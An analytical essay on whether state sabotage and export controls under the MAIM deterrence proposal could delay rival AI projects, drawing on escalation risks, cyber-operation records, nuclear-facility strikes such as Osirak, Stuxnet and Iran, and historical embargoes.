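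A missile fired from China at a data centre in the American interior would need intercontinental range, and almost every missile with that range has carried a nuclear warhead. China also has a shorter-range missile, the DF-26, that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. If the United States attacked such missiles during a fight over AI, China might think its nuclear forces were the real target. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres in remote places, which would reduce deaths but might worsen this problem if the sites were near missile fields.

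Public pressure could also push a state to fight, because leaders who would privately accept a loss might feel they had to retaliate once the public knew. A government can deal quietly with a spy in a laboratory, but it can't hide a burning building. Secrecy has sometimes helped rivals avoid this pressure. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones, and Washington kept quiet about it partly because it feared public demands to widen the war. Covert sabotage of AI could allow similar restraint. But employees of private companies would know about it and might talk, and investors might have a right to be told about a large loss.

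Military technology could also shorten the time states have to reconsider. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes fears that fast autonomous weapons could cause "flash wars" and that changing perceptions of power could lead states to escalate unintentionally.

A victim might also escalate deliberately. If it absorbed one attack without responding, the attacker might conclude that another would be safe. The victim would therefore have good reason to hit back hard enough to deter another attack, and the attacker would have the same reason to respond. If both sides climbed the escalation ladder as Hendrycks and Khoja advise, each would see weakness if the other held back, and a reason to go further if it stood firm.

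### The record of cyber operations

The best argument against these fears is that states have attacked one another's computers for decades without going to war over it. Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness, who catalogued more than 200 cyber operations between rival states since 2000, found that victims usually responded mildly or not at all. Cyber operations can also replace more violent attacks. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes, and American forces attacked Iranian military computers instead.

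In a survey experiment published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how the United States should respond to attacks that did the same damage by different means. People were considerably less willing to retaliate with force when the damage came from a cyberattack. This suggests that public opinion would also give a government more room to hold back after a cyberattack that ruined a training run than after a missile strike that caused the same delay.

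This evidence makes a war over one covert operation look unlikely. But most of the catalogued operations were spying, disruption or fairly minor damage, and governments had presumably avoided the ones they thought would provoke a war. Sabotage meant to decide who gets superintelligence would threaten something far more valuable. Few of the catalogued operations persuaded the victim to change its policy, so hacking may have stayed peaceful partly because it achieved so little. An operation powerful enough to stop a frontier project might be harder to ignore.

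The record is also too short to rule out a small risk of war from each operation, which would add up over many operations. If 200 operations have led to no wars, the true chance of war from each one could be close to zero, but it could also be as high as about 1.5%, since even at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing no wars. Holding back several companies for years would take many acts of sabotage, and at 1.5% each, a campaign of 30 would have about a 36% chance of causing a war.

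## What past attacks and embargoes achieved

Attacks on nuclear programmes resemble sabotage under MAIM more closely than most hacking does, because the attackers wanted to delay a weapon that did not yet exist. Embargoes on oil, machinery and minerals are the nearest precedents for chip controls. It is usually easier to find out what the target lost than how long it was delayed.

### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating. The attack took less than two minutes and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel had already tried and failed to stop the project through diplomacy, a press campaign and sabotage of the reactor's parts in France, and was probably also behind the murders of several scientists.

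Many officials came to regard the raid as a model. The former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak estimated in 2002 that it had set Iraq back by as much as 15 years. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, doubts that it caused much delay, because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for a bomb. The CIA thought the reactor could produce about 1 kilogram a year, the Iraqis 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. If a bomb needs at least 5 kilograms, producing enough for one would have taken five years on the CIA's figure and about seven and a half months on Israel's. Iraq would also have had to remove the plutonium without alerting the French technicians who worked there every day, and France could have stopped supplying fuel.

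Iraq responded by greatly expanding its nuclear programme, which Reiter reports grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Saddam Hussein freed the country's leading nuclear physicist from detention and put him to work on a bomb. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors could confirm that the reactor was in ruins, but work on the bomb continued elsewhere.

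Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and found that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq to use a slower and more difficult method. A decade later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Reiter, by contrast, says that in 1979 Saddam had already ordered his scientists to build one. That claim comes from the memoir of a defector, Khidhir Hamza, whose former co-author later accused him of exaggerating, so Braut-Hegghammer's account is probably more reliable.

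Jeremy Tamsett, whose case Reiter calls the best defence of the raid, notes that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. He argues that losing the reactor pushed Iraq into enriching uranium, which proved too hard. Reiter answers that unsolved problems in designing the weapon would have delayed Iraq anyway. But Iraq's chief scientist expected to have enough uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. Saddam's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 and the war that followed stopped him. According to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, American bombing in that war missed significant parts of the hidden programme, and inspectors had to destroy the rest.

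### Counting the attacks since 1941

One raid can't show what usually happens. After Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps set out to collect every known attack on a nuclear facility since 1941. Their paper, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2009), also includes cases up to 2000 in which a government seriously considered an attack but decided against it. In the 1980s, for example, the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant, but India called it off at the last minute. These cases let researchers study why some governments consider an attack and why only some go ahead.

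Governments were much more likely to consider attacking an authoritarian state than a democracy. They seldom went ahead unless the two countries had already fought each other. Surprisingly, the risk of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter governments. Other researchers later reran the 2010 version of Fuhrmann and Kreps's analysis with the original data and code, and got the same estimate for the effect of past violence. This rules out a mistake in the calculation, but the data leave out any government that kept its deliberations secret.

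In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) applied these findings to Iran. They thought an attack was less likely than the press implied, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. The two countries exchanged direct strikes in April and October 2024, and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. That sequence fits the pattern, though it is only one more case.

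Fuhrmann and Kreps also studied the effects of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, because the attackers often missed or didn't know where the important sites were. The sample is also smaller than the number of attacks suggests, because all the attacks on countries without nuclear weapons in Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* were aimed at four programmes, those of Nazi Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria.

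Attacks worked best when the target had one vital site and depended on foreign suppliers. France, for instance, declined to rebuild Iraq's Osirak reactor. Attacks also worked best long before the target was close to a bomb, when an attacker has the least legal justification. MAIM fits this pattern poorly because its main red line is an intelligence recursion, and a state that reaches it will already have years of experience and several large sites.

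*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer's 2011 policy brief for the Belfer Center, suggests why the effect of an attack depends on the target country's experience with the technology. A country that has barely started may decide that rebuilding would cost too much. Syria never rebuilt its reactor. A country that has mastered the technology can replace what it loses, and the attack may convince its leaders that they need a deterrent. In AI, the United States and China are both in the second group.

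### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. Journalists and researchers widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged it. According to international inspectors' records, Iran took about 1,000 of its roughly 8,700 installed centrifuges out of use around the end of 2009. Iran's centrifuges often broke down anyway, so the worm may not have caused every loss.

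Estimates of the delay vary widely. Officials in the Obama administration reportedly put it at 18 months to two years. According to the Arms Control Association article, the effects of cyberattacks on the centrifuges lasted only months. Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that even a delay of months was an overestimate, because Iran produced enriched uranium faster in 2010 than in 2009.

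The two sides are partly making different comparisons. Suppose a plant produces 100 units one year, plans to produce 200 the next and manages 120. Its output has risen by 20% but is 80 units short of its plan. Outsiders could count Iran's centrifuges and weigh its uranium, but they didn't know how fast Iran would have expanded without Stuxnet. Anyone trying to measure the effect of sabotage on an AI project would have the same difficulty, and would also have fewer things to count.

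The worm also spread to computers far from Natanz, and security researchers identified it in June 2010. Iran replaced the broken machines and invested in its own hackers. American officials blamed Iran for a 2012 attack that wiped data from about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over attacks on American banks.

The nuclear deal of 2015 removed many more centrifuges than sabotage had. Under the deal, Iran cut the number installed from about 19,000 to about 6,000, shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium and accepted closer inspection. Sabotage may have allowed more time for the talks, although economic sanctions were probably a bigger reason for Iran to negotiate. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, the year after the United States left the deal.

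### The strikes on Iran since June 2025

Over 12 days in June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. They destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. President Trump said the American strikes had "obliterated" the programme, but *Defense Department intelligence report* (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, 2025) described an early assessment that put the delay at only a few months.

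American intelligence agencies later settled on an estimate in between. According to the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, they thought before the attack that Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months, and afterwards that it would need nine months to a year. The strikes therefore added three to nine months. In May 2026, after two months of a new and larger war, the estimate had not changed. The attackers had mostly hit conventional military targets, and few important nuclear sites remained that they could easily and safely destroy.

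Those figures measure how long Iran would take to build a bomb if it rushed, which it might not do. The actual interruption has lasted longer. In the Associated Press' *Iran hasn’t tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes* (2026), Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said in October 2026 that his agency had seen no sign of repairs since June 2025. By then, the known plants had been out of action for 16 months.

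But Grossi's inspectors had not been able to visit the damaged sites. Before the bombing, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if it enriched the material further. The IAEA can no longer say where all of that uranium is. The agency had also planned to inspect a newly declared enrichment plant on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether the plant held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

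The attackers therefore destroyed machines but lost track of the material. An Iran specialist in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) concludes that "the capability is largely still there". But the damage could be greater than official estimates. David Albright, a former inspector, thinks Israel's killing of leading scientists has made it much less certain that Iran could build a working bomb, because some practical skills were lost with them.

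During the war, Iran choked off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) described continued disruption in August and a drain on American military stocks. The bombing had not made Iran more willing to compromise. American intelligence analysts thought in July that further strikes were unlikely to soften its position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

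In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The direct fighting had lasted 12 days at that point, but five months later it resumed as a much larger war. The analogy still supports their claim that a state will use force against a technology it fears, but it gives much less support to the hope that early force will keep a conflict small.

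### Two decisions not to attack China

Iraq, Syria and Iran were all much weaker than their attackers. A closer parallel to the United States and China today is China's nuclear programme in the 1960s, which both the United States and the Soviet Union considered attacking.

President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb. According to Fuhrmann, his options for stopping it included small nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would join in action against China's nuclear programme or tolerate it, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. State Department planners then concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks, and that bombing would probably only buy time. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed not to launch an unprovoked attack,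 and China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

American intelligence had also misread the programme. Analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium and thought a test in 1964 unlikely. China used enriched uranium, from a plant the analysts hadn't thought was ready. An attack based on this assessment might have hit the wrong site and left the first bomb on schedule.

The Soviet Union came closer to attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought over a border island in March. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to such an attack, and Soviet officials dropped similar hints elsewhere. China already had a few nuclear weapons by then, and an attack might have led to a long land war against an enormous army. The United States made clear that it would not go along with an attack.

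The Soviet threat won a limited concession when China agreed to border talks, which began in October. But China's leaders feared the talks might be cover for a surprise attack, so they left Beijing that month and put their forces on alert. China kept its weapons. The threat also helped push it closer to the United States, Moscow's main rival, and President Nixon visited in 1972.

Neither decision fits easily with the finding that fear of retaliation doesn't deter attackers. Fuhrmann says that the United States did not attack China partly because of the likely military consequences. The statistical finding may hold only because most of the countries in the data had little ability to retaliate. If so, it would be a poor guide to how a nuclear-armed state would treat another nuclear-armed state's AI.

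American officials also came to see the technology as less dangerous. Kennedy feared that a Chinese bomb would transform world politics, but the planners who studied it expected a manageable problem, and they were largely right. A government considering an attack on a rival's AI might also conclude that the threat is manageable, but if the AI could overturn nuclear deterrence, waiting would be much more dangerous than it was in 1964.

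### Four embargoes

Embargoes often cause economic damage without producing the political result that the sender wants. The table separates the two.

| Embargo | Economic damage | Political result | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US oil to Japan, 1941 | Japan lost most of its oil imports | No withdrawal from China; war within five months | Japan seized oilfields in South-East Asia |
| Western technology to the Soviet bloc, 1949–94 | Later and costlier access to advanced equipment | Few direct concessions | Copying, theft and secret purchases |
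| Arab oil, 1973–74 | World price roughly quadrupled | Friendlier European and Japanese statements; Israel kept most of the land | Reserves, new oilfields and fuel saving |
| Chinese rare earths to Japan, 2010 | Steep but temporary price rises | Japan freed a ship's captain but kept the disputed islands | New suppliers, recycling and substitutes |

The embargo on Japan did the most damage and had the worst result. Japan bought about 80% of its oil from the United States, which froze Japanese assets in July 1941 after Japan's troops moved into southern Indochina. Britain and the Dutch East Indies also cut off supplies. The head of the Japanese naval staff told the emperor that oil reserves would last two years, or 18 months in a war. Every month of negotiation therefore left the navy with less fuel for a war.

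Washington's conditions came to include withdrawal from China, which Japan's leaders considered worse than risking war. Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt intended a complete cut-off. Some think he expected to allow some sales, and that officials including Dean Acheson made the freeze total by refusing to release the money to pay for them.

The Western controls lasted much longer without causing a war. The United States and its allies ran them through CoCom, an informal committee meant to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. It is fairer to judge the controls by whether they delayed Soviet technology than by whether they won concessions. Soviet computers fell years behind, and in the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to copy IBM's machines. But central planning would have slowed Soviet computing anyway, and nobody has convincingly separated its effect from that of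 the controls.

CoCom was expensive for its members as well. A panel of the American national academies estimated in 1987 that export controls had cost the US economy about $9 billion in 1985. Companies also had reason to evade the controls. In the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary sold the Soviet Union advanced machine tools for making ship propellers, and American officials said this helped make Soviet submarines quieter.

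In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab oil producers cut production and refused to supply the United States, the Netherlands and a few other countries. The refusal achieved little, because traders redirected oil from elsewhere, but the production cuts raised prices for everyone. The producers wanted Israel to leave the land it had occupied in 1967. They lifted the embargo on the United States in March 1974 without achieving this, although the embargo probably made Washington work harder for the partial withdrawals that Israel did accept.

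Importers then made themselves harder to hurt. They set up the International Energy Agency in 1974 to share oil in an emergency, built up reserves and drilled in Alaska and the North Sea. OPEC, the main exporters' group, produced about half of the world's oil in 1973 but under a third in 1985.

The fourth embargo may not have happened. In September 2010 Japan detained a Chinese fishing captain after a collision near islands that both countries claim. Traders said that China had stopped shipping rare earths to Japan, but Beijing denied it, and the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston later found no uniform fall in Japanese import data. Japan released the captain on 24 September, within days of the first reports and while under other kinds of pressure, so a rare earth embargo can explain little of that decision.

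China had already cut its export quotas that July, and prices of several rare earths rose at least fivefold by mid-2011 before falling sharply. Japan helped finance an Australian producer, Lynas, and over the following decade reduced China's share of Japan's supply from about 90% to about 60%. Fifteen years after the scare, most of the world still relied on Chinese refineries, and China's 2025 export licensing rules could still stop a car factory in Chicago. A short embargo gives buyers a reason to find other suppliers, but that reason soon weakens when Chinese material is cheap.

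### How often sanctions work

In the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott tried to measure the success of sanctions across many more cases, covering 115 episodes since 1914. They gave each episode two scores from one to four, one for how far the sender got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed, and multiplied them. A product of nine or more counted as success. A complete concession to which sanctions contributed little was therefore a failure (4 × 2 = 8), while a partial concession to which they contributed substantially was a success (3 × 3 = 9).

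Forty of the 115 cases, or about 35%, counted as successes under this method. In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed those 40 and accepted only five, about 4% of the 115. He argued that, of the other 35, force had decided 18, the target had made no real concession in eight, six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were impossible to judge.

Elliott replied that Pape was asking whether sanctions could replace force, whereas she and her colleagues had asked whether sanctions contributed to a result. Pape's figure is more relevant to a government that wants to use export controls because it has ruled out an attack, while one that plans to combine controls with threats and diplomacy can take some encouragement from the higher figure. Neither figure measures how many months an embargo delays a technology, which is what matters most to supporters of chip controls.

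Both counts also leave out the sanctions that governments never had to impose. Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that American law since the late 1970s has discouraged countries that depend on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programmes. The countries that go ahead are mainly those with less to lose, so sanctions on them usually fail. If Miller is right, the record of imposed sanctions understates what the threat of an embargo can do, and the same could be true of threats to attack. But neither the United States nor China depends on the other the way Taiwan or South Korea depended on American protection.

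### What carries over to AI

In most of these cases the target responded by making itself harder to hurt in the same way. Iraq hid its programme, Iran shut out inspectors and oil importers built up reserves. A state that relies on denial for years should therefore expect success to become harder with each attack or embargo. The time it gains is useful only if something else changes meanwhile. War and inspections stopped Iraq before its new programme produced a bomb, and talks followed Stuxnet. Hendrycks and Khoja want the years that MAIM might gain to produce verified limits, but the strikes on Iran reduced inspection.

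Private ownership makes the response to an attack on AI harder to predict. Saddam could expand his nuclear programme because he controlled the budget. An American AI laboratory would need its investors, insurers and customers to stay, and some might leave. If they did, the government could take over with public money and military secrecy, much as happened in Iraq. Private ownership also weakens embargoes, because the companies that lose sales will lobby against them and some will break the rules.

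AI advances much faster than nuclear technology, so a short delay matters more. A setback of three to nine months made little difference to Iran's decades-long nuclear programme, but it could eliminate a lead in AI. However, research continues at other sites and companies while a project is stopped. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, that ability needs only about 44% as much after nine months. A developer that lost half its chips could then use the rest to train the model it had planned, whereas an enrichment plant that lost half its centrifuges would get no similar gain in efficiency.

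An attack does more harm when civilians depend on the target. Osirak was officially a civilian reactor, but hardly anyone depended on it, whereas a large data centre may serve banks and hospitals in several countries. Paying customers also give the owner a reason to rebuild that doesn't depend on a decision by political leaders. Iran has apparently left its enrichment plants in ruins, while Amazon began restoring its Gulf services within days, though it often ran them from other countries.

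Software is the easiest part of an AI project to save. Iran remained within a year of a bomb because its uranium survived. Inspectors had once measured that stock to a tenth of a kilogram, but nobody can count a developer's backup copies of its code and half-trained model. The developer would still need chips to finish training, so an attack or embargo that denied it hardware could hold it back, much as the loss of centrifuges held back Iran. Once the model is finished, a single stolen copy would give another country the capability that years of export controls had kept from it.
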